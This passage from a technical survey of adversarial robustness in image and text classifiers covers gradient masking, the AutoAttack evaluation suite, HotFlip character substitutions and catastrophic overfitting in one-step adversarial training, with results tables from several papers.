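- The defence includes an operation with no useful slope, such as rounding each pixel to one of a few levels.
- The defence changes the image or the network at random on every run. A single gradient then reflects one random draw and may not apply to the next.
- The defence passes the image through a network many times in a row. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all these passes, so the gradient can become too small or too large to use. A hundred factors of 0.8 multiply to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a hundred factors of 1.2 to about 8 × 10⁷.

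Training can also cause unintended masking. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) describes an ImageNet network that was trained on one-step attacks and resists them, but remains vulnerable to multi-step attacks and to examples made on an undefended network.

Croce and Hein point out that large scores can make the computed gradient zero. Suppose a network has two labels and scores the right one 5 higher than the wrong one. In the usual log loss, the wrong label then has a probability of 0.7%. Multiplying both scores by 100 changes none of the network's answers, but it raises the lead to 500 and lowers the wrong label's probability to about 10⁻²¹⁷. A standard 32-bit number cannot store anything that small, so the computer rounds it to zero. The computed gradient is then zero too, and FGSM returns the original image.

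One published CIFAR-10 defence labels 81.30% of unchanged images correctly. APGD with the log loss lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%, while the full set of four attacks lowered it to 40.22%. When Croce and Hein divided the network's scores by a constant, far fewer gradient entries were zero, and ordinary PGD gave a much better estimate of the defence's accuracy under attack.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that testers can check.

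| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks do better than multi-step attacks | A multi-step attack can correct its direction, so it has probably become stuck |
| Attacks without access to the network's gradients do better than attacks with access | The second kind of attacker has more information |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | A search that follows useful slopes should beat guessing |
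| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | The larger box contains every input in the smaller one |
| An unlimited budget does not give 100% success | The attacker could replace the image entirely |

They caution that these signs may not reveal every case of masking. A sign can also appear without masking, as when PGD does worse than FGSM on a linear classifier. The undefended ImageNet network above lost less accuracy at ε = 16 than at ε = 8, more because of the one-step attack's limitations than because of any property of the network.

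PGD training shows mixed signs of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues believed that it does not mask gradients, and later results on CIFAR-10 support them. The best gradient attack reduced the Mądry network's accuracy to 44.28%, while Square Attack reduced it only to 53.10%. On the MNIST network, Square Attack did better than the gradient attacks in the same comparison, which is the second warning sign, but the difference was only 2 points, so any masking there hides few errors.

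### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein attributed many poor evaluations to PGD's fixed step size, the log loss and a lack of variety in the attacks. In response, they developed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that doesn't need tuning for each defence. An image counts as vulnerable if any of the four succeeds.

APGD with the log loss explores the box with large steps, then refines the result with smaller ones. Its first steps have size 2ε, large enough to cross the whole box. At set points during the search, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it continues from the best input found so far.

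AutoAttack then runs APGD with a second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its basic form, this is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the right label's score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the right label scores 8 and the next two score 5 and 2, the DLR loss is (5 − 8)/(8 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5, so large scores no longer make the gradient vanish. AutoAttack uses a version that targets one wrong label at a time and repeats the search for nine labels.

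Of the other two attacks, FAB looks for the nearest adversarial example instead of the input with the highest loss, again for nine labels. Square Attack makes up to 5,000 random attempts and uses only the network's scores, so misleading gradients do not affect it. The two APGD parts alone can take 1,000 pairs of forward and backward passes per image, compared with one pair for FGSM.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from published defences. On 48 of them, it found a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. The exception was the network that Qin and colleagues had trained to have a nearly linear loss. Its original test used 200 steps from each of 180 starting points and gave an accuracy 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack did.

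Each of the four attacks can fail badly when used alone. One CIFAR-10 network had 89.48% accuracy under APGD with the log loss but 0% under APGD with the DLR loss. Another had 79.28% accuracy under FAB, the same as with no attack, but 20.44% under Square Attack.

The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Over 43 networks, the best version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with the log loss and 50.47% with the DLR loss. Switching from PGD to APGD lowered accuracy by only 0.84 points with the log loss and 1.94 points with the DLR loss. Aiming at particular wrong labels strengthened the attack further in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. This agrees with Kurakin and colleagues, who found that small steps worked far better when aimed at a chosen label.

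A certificate makes it possible to check AutoAttack on one of these networks, an MNIST network. Its accuracy was 93.96% under AutoAttack, and a proof guarantees at least 93.32% under any allowed perturbation. AutoAttack therefore missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of the images. This network was trained for certification, however, and AutoAttack may miss more on networks without certificates.

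Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim that it finds the worst case. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, also accounts for the possibility of better attacks. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it lists each network's best known accuracy beside the AutoAttack result.

### How far a one-step test overstates robustness

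Recent papers still report FGSM accuracy, usually alongside stronger tests. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses FGSM, three multi-step attacks and AutoAttack. The CIFAR-10 results in *SORA* (2026) allow a direct comparison. In the table's training column, the number after "PGD" is the number of attack steps used in training, and TRADES is a related training method. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the drop in accuracy under FGSM as a share of the drop under AutoAttack.

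| Network | Training | Unchanged images | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack | Share of the drop found by FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | PGD-2 | 83.8% | 53.3% | 46.9% | 42.3% | 73% |
| PreActResNet-18 | PGD-10 | 79.4% | 54.4% | 50.6% | 46.2% | 75% |
| PreActResNet-18 | TRADES | 78.5% | 54.2% | 50.9% | 46.5% | 76% |
| ResNet-18 | PGD-10 | 79.2% | 54.6% | 51.0% | 46.5% | 75% |
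| WideResNet-28 | PGD-2 | 87.3% | 55.2% | 47.0% | 42.7% | 72% |
| WideResNet-28 | PGD-10 | 83.3% | 57.0% | 51.9% | 47.2% | 73% |

FGSM overstates robust accuracy by about 8 to 13 points compared with AutoAttack. Ten PGD steps reduce that error by roughly half or more, but still overstate robust accuracy by 4 to 5 points.

The overstatement varies, so a tester cannot just subtract it. On PreActResNet-18, 10-step training looks only 1 point better than 2-step training under FGSM, but it is almost 4 points better under AutoAttack. The overstatement is far larger for networks with masked gradients. When *SORA* applied FGSM training to the same architecture, average accuracy was 69.65% under FGSM, the highest of any training method listed here for that architecture, but 0.00% under AutoAttack.

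Larger tests without FGSM results also show a gap between PGD and AutoAttack. *ExGrad* (2026) reports 55.2% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 51.8% under AutoAttack for a PGD-trained WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10. On a smaller WideResNet, accuracy falls from 53.4% under PGD to 52.7% under APGD with the log loss, then to 49.2% under APGD with the targeted DLR loss. The other two parts of AutoAttack lower it by another 0.03 points. Most of the additional errors AutoAttack found therefore came from a gradient attack with a different loss. *ExGrad* uses the saved version of each network with the highest PGD accuracy on the test set, which may widen the gap somewhat.

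On ImageNet, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares PGD with 100 steps and AutoAttack at a budget of 4 colour levels. For eleven robust networks from RobustBench, accuracy is 2.3 to 6.0 points higher under PGD. The choice of attack can also change how networks rank. One network leads another by 48.4% to 46.0% under PGD but trails it by 42.4% to 43.1% under AutoAttack, although the AutoAttack difference is only seven of the 1,000 test images.

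### Text and other discrete inputs

The attacks so far rely on changing pixels by small amounts. Text doesn't allow this, because there is no character between "a" and "b". The gradient can still help an attacker decide which replacements to try.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, represent each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks its place in the alphabet. Replacing a with b moves the 1 from one place to the other. The straight-line estimate of the resulting change in loss is

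(slope of the loss for b) − (slope of the loss for a).

One forward and one backward pass give all the slopes, so the attacker can rank every possible replacement at once. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 possible single-character replacements, and testing them exactly would take a forward pass for each.

The ranking can be wrong because replacing a character is a large jump, and the slope may change on the way. Suppose a network turns characters a, b and c into the numbers 0, 1 and 3, and its loss at the number e is e − 0.4e². The slope at a is 1, so the estimated gain in loss is 1 for b and 3 for c. The true gain is 0.6 for b and −0.6 for c, so the replacement that ranks highest would lower the loss. With pixels, an attacker could take a smaller step to make the estimate more accurate, but no smaller step exists between two characters.

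HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradient after each replacement. It uses beam search, which keeps several promising altered texts at each stage and extends them all. With ten texts and 20 replacements, this takes about 200 pairs of forward and backward passes. In the 200-character example, testing every option exactly at each stage would take about 2.8 million forward passes.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that sorts news stories into four topics. Changing one letter of "mood" changed the classifier's label for a story about Soweto from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95% confidence). With at most 10% of characters changed, beam search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the stories, even when success required at least 90% confidence in the wrong topic. A search that kept only one altered text did worse, particularly when the required confidence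 was high.

They also used a faster version that chooses all its replacements from a single ranking, much as FGSM takes its whole step from one gradient. They trained a classifier on texts made this way and then attacked it with the full beam search, which updates its gradients. The attack still succeeded 69.32% of the time, compared with 98.16% against an ordinary classifier.

These success rates do not measure how often the top-ranked replacement is the best one, since a search can succeed with a weaker one. For a single replacement, a tester can check the ranking by running the network on every candidate and comparing the true changes in loss with the estimates.

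Strict limits on the permitted replacements make such exact checks easier. For a classifier that reads whole words, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a replacement only if it had a similar meaning and the same part of speech, among other conditions. They found adversarial examples with one or two replacements for only 41 sentences, or 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. If each word in a 20-word sentence has ten permitted substitutes, there are 200 ways to replace one word and 19,000 ways to replace two, so a computer can find the exact worst case by trying them all. But there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ ways to replace ten words, which is too many to try, so the tester again has to rely on a search that may miss the worst case.

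## Training experiments with one-step inputs

Adversarial training lowers the loss only on the inputs that the attack finds, so the optimiser may move towards weights for which the attack misses the worst inputs. FGSM is especially prone to this failure because it relies on the gradient at a single point.

### Early results and label leaking

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, with half of the training loss for each image coming from the original and half from a newly generated FGSM version with ε = 0.25. The error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The error rate on unchanged test images also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, so the method seemed to reduce ordinary overfitting too.

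The 17.9% is only a lower bound on the adversarial error, because the test used the same one-step attack as the training. Another result suggests that the true error was higher. The new network misclassified 19.6% of FGSM examples made on the original network, slightly more than it did of examples made with its own gradients. This is a warning sign of gradient masking.

In 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio found that, after FGSM training on ImageNet, their network labelled FGSM images more accurately than unchanged ones, an effect they called label leaking. FGSM uses the right label to compute the gradient, so the pattern it adds to the image depends on that label. Because a single step makes a simple, predictable change, the network can more easily learn to infer the label from the pattern. They advised against one-step attacks that use the right label and preferred a step towards the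 least likely label.

A network can label FGSM images accurately without being robust. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images with a budget of 8 colour levels. It correctly labelled 90.3% of unchanged images and 95.1% of FGSM images, but 0.0% of PGD images.

### How training can favour a bad estimate

Tramèr and colleagues explained in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* why FGSM training can go wrong even when the optimiser lowers the training loss. The loss can fall because the loss surface comes to curve sharply near each image, so that FGSM's linear estimate leads it to a harmless input.

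An invented example shows why the optimiser may produce the bend. The losses below depend on one number, δ, between −1 and 1, and FGSM starts at δ = 0.

| Network | Loss | Where FGSM lands | Loss there | Highest loss in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 3 + δ | δ = 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Flatter loss | 3 + 0.5δ | δ = 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Bent loss | 3 + 2δ − 5·ReLU(δ − 0.5) | δ = 1 | 2.5 | 4 |

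Only the flatter loss makes the network more robust, but FGSM training favours the bent loss because it is 1 lower at the point FGSM reaches. PGD with small steps would stop near the peak at δ = 0.5, so PGD training would favour the flatter loss.

This failure is separate from the Σ₂ᵖ-completeness of robust training, because it can occur even when the optimiser succeeds completely.

Tramèr and colleagues responded by adding adversarial examples made on other, fixed networks to the training data. Curvature in the new network's loss does not weaken those examples. They also proposed a one-step attack that first moves the input a small random step away from the curved region, then computes the gradient.

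### Catastrophic overfitting, batch by batch

FGSM training can work well for many epochs and then fail suddenly. Wong, Rice and Kolter named this catastrophic overfitting in 2020. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 colour levels. Within one epoch, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%, while the network remained robust to FGSM. All three training runs collapsed between epochs 19 and 21.

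An epoch in this setup has about 383 batches, so measurements taken once per epoch show only a before and an after. Pan repeated the training and saved the weights as often as every 25 batches. The collapse then had three stages:

1. The attack directions separate. Over 200 to 300 batches, the cosine similarity between the FGSM direction and a PGD direction falls from 0.79 to 0.32. A value of 1 would mean the same direction, and 0 would mean a right angle.
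2. Accuracy under PGD collapses, mostly within 75 batches. Between two sets of weights saved 100 batches apart, it fell from 44% to 11%, and the cosine similarity fell from 0.82 to 0.00.
3. FGSM stops producing harder images. The network now trains on what are in effect ordinary images, and its accuracy on unchanged images rises. Over the same 100 batches, it went from 73% to 80%.

A short PGD test can miss the collapse. A ten-step test revealed it, but a test with three steps of 2 colour levels each showed accuracy rising to 86%.

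The images become vulnerable at different times. Of the 1,000 validation images, Pan followed those that the network initially labelled correctly under PGD. About 16% of them became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. The right label tended to have a smaller lead on these images, with a median of 1.02 compared with 1.62 for the others. In a separate training run, the images became vulnerable in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

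*SORA* contains a further test, which attacks a collapsed CIFAR-10 network with FGSM at different budgets.

| Budget in colour levels | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38.2% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 91.3% | 0.0% |
| 9 | 58.1% | 0.0% |
| 13 | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| 17 | 41.2% | 0.0% |

True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, so the jump from 38.2% to 91.3% must come from the attack. *SORA* calls this pattern epsilon overfitting. The network has a low loss around the points where a full-size FGSM step lands, but not at points closer to the original image. This resembles the bent loss in the example above, where a shorter step would have raised the loss more.

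### Random starts, gradient alignment and larger noise

Wong and colleagues proposed training with the one-step attack from a random start. The random start requires no extra passes, and it changes where the gradient is measured each time, so a bend at one fixed distance from the image is less likely to defeat the attack. They reported 45% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8 colour levels, after six minutes of training. On ImageNet, with a budget of 2 levels, they reached 43% in 12 hours. They reported that the earlier "free" method took 10 hours on CIFAR-10 and 50 hours on ImageNet, though part of their saving came from general techniques for faster training.

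A random start delays the collapse or makes it less likely, but does not always prevent it. *SORA* reports that PreActResNet-18 networks trained using FGSM with a random start have an average accuracy of 42.5% under AutoAttack. For ResNet-18, a very similar network, the average is 14.2% with a standard deviation of 20 points, which suggests that only some of the runs collapsed.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion attacked the bend directly in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. They added a penalty, known as GradAlign, to the training loss:

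1 − cos(gradient at x, gradient at x + η),

where η is a random change within the budget. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way, as they do on a linear loss. To lower it, the training program must compute how the weights affect a gradient, which requires backpropagating through backpropagation.

This makes the penalty slow. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) measured 94 minutes of training on CIFAR-10 with GradAlign, compared with 33 for plain FGSM. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small colour images in 200 classes, GradAlign took almost ten hours and PGD training just under eight, so the penalty cancelled the speed advantage of using one step.

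In 2022, De Jorge and colleagues introduced N-FGSM, a remedy that needs less computation. It adds random noise of up to 2ε in either direction to each pixel, takes a sign step of ε from there and does not clip the result to the box. Some pixels therefore change by up to 3ε in training, although the tests allow only ε. N-FGSM needs no more passes than plain FGSM, but it lowers accuracy on unchanged images. In *SORA*, a PreActResNet-18 reaches 79.1% on these images with N-FGSM and 82.6% with the ordinary random start. Ten-step PGD training gives about the same accuracy on unchanged images as N-FGSM, so the loss may come with robustness in general.

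Another remedy, AAER, adds a penalty to discourage "abnormal" adversarial examples, whose loss is lower after the attack than before. In the bent example, the FGSM point is abnormal because its loss is 2.5, down from 3 at the original input.

### Adjusting the length of the step

The method that gives *SORA* its name keeps the single step but changes its length. Let p be the sign of the gradient g at the attack's starting point. The slope of the loss along p is then ‖g‖₁. At the end of the step, the gradient is g′ and the slope is p·g′. Define

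v = p·g′ / ‖g‖₁.

On a linear loss, the slope does not change and v is 1. If the slope instead falls at a steady rate, it reaches zero, and the loss peaks along the line, at a distance of α/(1 − v), where α is the step length. In the bent example, the slope goes from 2 to −3 over a step of 1, so v is −1.5 and the formula gives a distance of 0.4. The loss there is 3.8, close to the maximum of 4, even though the slope changes abruptly.

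*SORA* replaces α with a fixed constant of 0.02, averages v over recent batches and limits the step length to 2ε. It then draws a separate length for each pixel, between zero and the computed step length. The gradient g′ takes little extra computation, because backpropagation already goes nearly all the way back to the input to compute the slopes for the weights. The method applies the new length to the next batch, so it needs no extra passes.

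With these settings and a budget of 8 colour levels, the step is at its maximum length whenever v is above about 0.68. On CIFAR-10, the step stayed at its maximum after a few early batches, so the adjustment hardly ever changed it. On PathMNIST, a collection of small images of bowel tissue in nine classes, the adjustment changed the step length throughout training.

The table compares the remedies by their accuracy under AutoAttack, using the averages in *SORA*. The budget is 8 colour levels, and the network is PreActResNet-18 unless the heading names another. "PGD-2" and "PGD-10" are PGD training with two and ten steps.

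| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | CIFAR-100 | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| FGSM with a random start | 42.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| GradAlign | 42.5% | 43.6% | 20.7% | 0.8% |
| N-FGSM | 44.0% | 45.3% | 21.8% | 1.9% |
| AAER | 44.0% | 45.3% | 21.7% | 1.9% |
| SORA | 43.8% | 45.0% | 21.6% | 35.5% |
| PGD-2 | 42.3% | 42.7% | 20.7% | 40.8% |
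| PGD-10 | 46.2% | 47.2% | 22.9% | 50.7% |

On the CIFAR data sets, the better one-step methods come within about 1 to 2.5 points of ten-step training. On PathMNIST, most of them fail, and SORA is still 15 points behind ten-step training. PGD-2 does better there than any one-step method in the table, and it needs only one more pair of passes per batch than most of them.

SORA's lead over other one-step methods on PathMNIST should be read with some caution, because its developers used that data set to choose two of its settings, while the table uses settings from earlier papers for the other methods. The developers also tried other settings for the competitors. Halving the step size of N-FGSM raised its PathMNIST accuracy under ten-step PGD from 18.8% to 37.1%, but lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 48.7% to 39.8%. For GradAlign, the best of five penalty strengths reached only 8.7% on PathMNIST.

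Searching for good settings also uses up the training time saved. Five one-step runs need a total of 10 pairs of forward and backward passes per batch, almost as many as the 11 for one PGD-10 run.

A remedy that works at one budget may also fail at a larger one. Training with MultiGrad, which compares gradients from several starting points, gave 36.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 12 colour levels but 0.0% at 16. Training with N-FGSM still gave 29.2% at 16 levels, though accuracy on unchanged images fell to 61.2%.

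### What causes the collapse

Researchers agree that FGSM stops finding harmful inputs during the collapse, but disagree about why. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute this to the loss of local linearity. They showed that the collapse can happen even in a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters.

The timing supports them over the view that abnormal examples start the collapse. In one CIFAR-10 run tracked in *SORA*, the alignment between gradients began to fall around batch 3,775. The accuracies under FGSM and PGD separated visibly around batch 3,825, and the share of abnormal examples rose only after that. The bent example follows a similar order as the bend gets stronger. At a strength of 3 instead of 5, FGSM already overshoots the peak, but its loss of 3.5 is still above the starting value of 3. The example becomes abnormal only when the bend is stronger than 4.

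Abnormal examples could still make an existing bend worse, because the network then trains on points that are already easy. But penalizing them seems to add little. AAER and N-FGSM have nearly identical results in the table above. Pan and Yao's version of AAER that adds the penalty to N-FGSM scored 47.4% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.8% for N-FGSM alone.

The loss of linearity describes how the attack fails, but not what the network learns instead. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network responds to a small trigger in the image. They argue that the FGSM pattern contains a weak trigger for the correct label and that the network comes to rely on it.

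The strongest evidence for this view is that accuracy can rise under attack. *SORA* reports a collapsed FGSM-trained network on Tiny-ImageNet that labels 36.6% of unchanged images correctly but 88.2% of FGSM images. If FGSM had merely become harmless, the two figures would be about equal, so the added pattern must carry information about the right label, as in label leaking. A bend in the loss makes this possible, but does not by itself imply that FGSM will make the network correctly label images it otherwise gets wrong.

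Zhao and colleagues tested their explanation on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16 colour levels. They kept a running average of the FGSM patterns for each label and added a penalty meant to push individual patterns away from that average. FGSM training with a random start normally ended with 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, but adding the penalty raised this to 14.8%. It is unclear from the printed formula how the penalty works, because it depends on the weights through the sign function. The slope of that function is zero almost everywhere, so ordinary backpropagation through the penalty would not change the weights.

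Some of their other measurements fit the trigger explanation less well. Patterns for the same label were less alike under FGSM training than under PGD training, although a shared trigger should make them more alike. After the collapse, the patterns for different labels also overlapped almost completely. Zhao and colleagues reply that the triggers make up only a small part of each pattern.

They also found that collapsed networks contain some weights far from the average of their layer. Penalising these outliers kept all three runs stable, with a final accuracy of 15.7% under AutoAttack. They suspect that the outliers form a separate pathway for detecting the trigger. Pan's results suggest that the change is more spread out. When Pan restored the blocks of weights that had changed most, accuracy under PGD rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. The two results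 do not directly conflict, because Pan restored whole blocks instead of single weights and used a smaller budget.

Pan attributes the collapse to the weights drifting in a direction that hardly affects the training loss. The evidence is that moving in a straight line from a running average of past weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but removed 69% to 77% of the accuracy under PGD. If the training loss is nearly flat in that direction, its gradient will do little to correct the drift.

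The averaged network stayed robust throughout the collapse, at 44% to 46% under PGD. Pan takes this as a sign that averaging cancels the drift, but the average would barely change over such a short period anyway. Each update moves it only 0.05% of the way towards the current weights, so after 100 batches the new weights make up less than 5% of it. Longer records are more informative, and they differ between datasets. In seven of 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs, the average never collapsed before training ended. In all nine collapsed CIFAR-100 runs, it collapsed between one and 29 epochs after the current weights did.

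Random drift also does not explain plain FGSM training, where Pan made most of these measurements. Resetting the weights to their average does not save such a run, which Pan attributes to a persistent bias that pulls the average along too. Something must therefore push the weights toward collapse, as the argument of Tramèr and colleagues would predict. Pan did not find a lower training loss at the collapsed weights than at the average. But averaged weights often have a lower loss than current ones even in healthy training, so this comparison could miss a drop in loss caused by the collapse.

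The evidence is fairly consistent that gradient directions change before accuracy falls, but it does not show why the weights change. The proposed explanations may describe different parts of one process. For example, a network could drift into a region where its loss is curved, then learn to infer the label from the FGSM perturbation.

### How close one-step training comes to PGD training

Pan and Yao trained more than twenty methods with the same code, for 100 epochs each and without extra data. The budget was 8 colour levels. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs, and training time in minutes.

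| Training | CIFAR-10 | Time | CIFAR-100 | Time | Tiny-ImageNet | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 33 | 16.6% | 35 | 14.9% | 135 |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.1% | 32 | 21.4% | 34 | 16.3% | 135 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 32 | 24.9% | 34 | 18.8% | 136 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 94 | 25.4% | 94 | 17.9% | 599 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 43 | 26.6% | 39 | 19.9% | 191 |
| PGD | 50.5% | 117 | 26.9% | 117 | 19.8% | 476 |

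LIET, a one-step method from 2025, addresses the cause of label leaking by removing label information during training. It comes within 0.5 points of PGD on all three data sets and takes a third to two fifths of the time. Pan and Yao are also among its developers, so a comparison by an independent group would be useful. N-FGSM is faster still, taking 27% to 29% of PGD's time, but is 1 to 2.7 points less accurate.

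Plain FGSM training reaches 37.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 here but 0.0% in *SORA*, probably because Pan and Yao evaluate a running average of the weights and keep the version with the highest accuracy under PGD on held-out images. This can recover a usable network from a run that later collapses, so the 37.3% does not show that plain FGSM training is stable.

Averaging also affects the comparison with PGD. The PGD row in the table uses averaged weights, like the other rows. Without averaging, PGD training has only 44.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and several one-step methods beat it easily. Pan and Yao state that one-step methods can surpass PGD training, and their results support this much more strongly for PGD without averaging. With averaging, the only one-step method that beats PGD in their results is LIET, by 0.1 points on Tiny-ImageNet.

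The loss in Pan's later method keeps the network's outputs on the original and attacked images close together, which requires a third forward pass. The method also resets the weights to their running average if accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.5% on CIFAR-10, 27.2% on CIFAR-100 and 20.5% on Tiny-ImageNet. Training took 63 minutes, compared with about two hours for PGD training.

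These figures match PGD on CIFAR-10 and exceed it by 0.25 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 on Tiny-ImageNet. Pan tuned the strength of two terms in the loss separately for each data set, so these small leads may partly reflect the tuning. The guard never activated in the reported CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet runs, so any improvement there came from the new loss.

On CIFAR-10, two of four runs without the guard collapsed and ended with about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. The guard is also sensitive to timing. With a threshold of 8 points, one run ended at 50.6% accuracy. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and the run ended at 7.9%.

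None of the four guarded CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, but four runs are too few to show that the method is reliable. As Pan notes, the result is consistent with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The guard can also miss a collapse that doesn't lower accuracy on the held-out images. In one collapsed run without the guard, accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed at 59% on the held-out images, while accuracy under 50-step PGD on the test images fell to 26%. A guard that monitored the held-out accuracy would not have reset that run.
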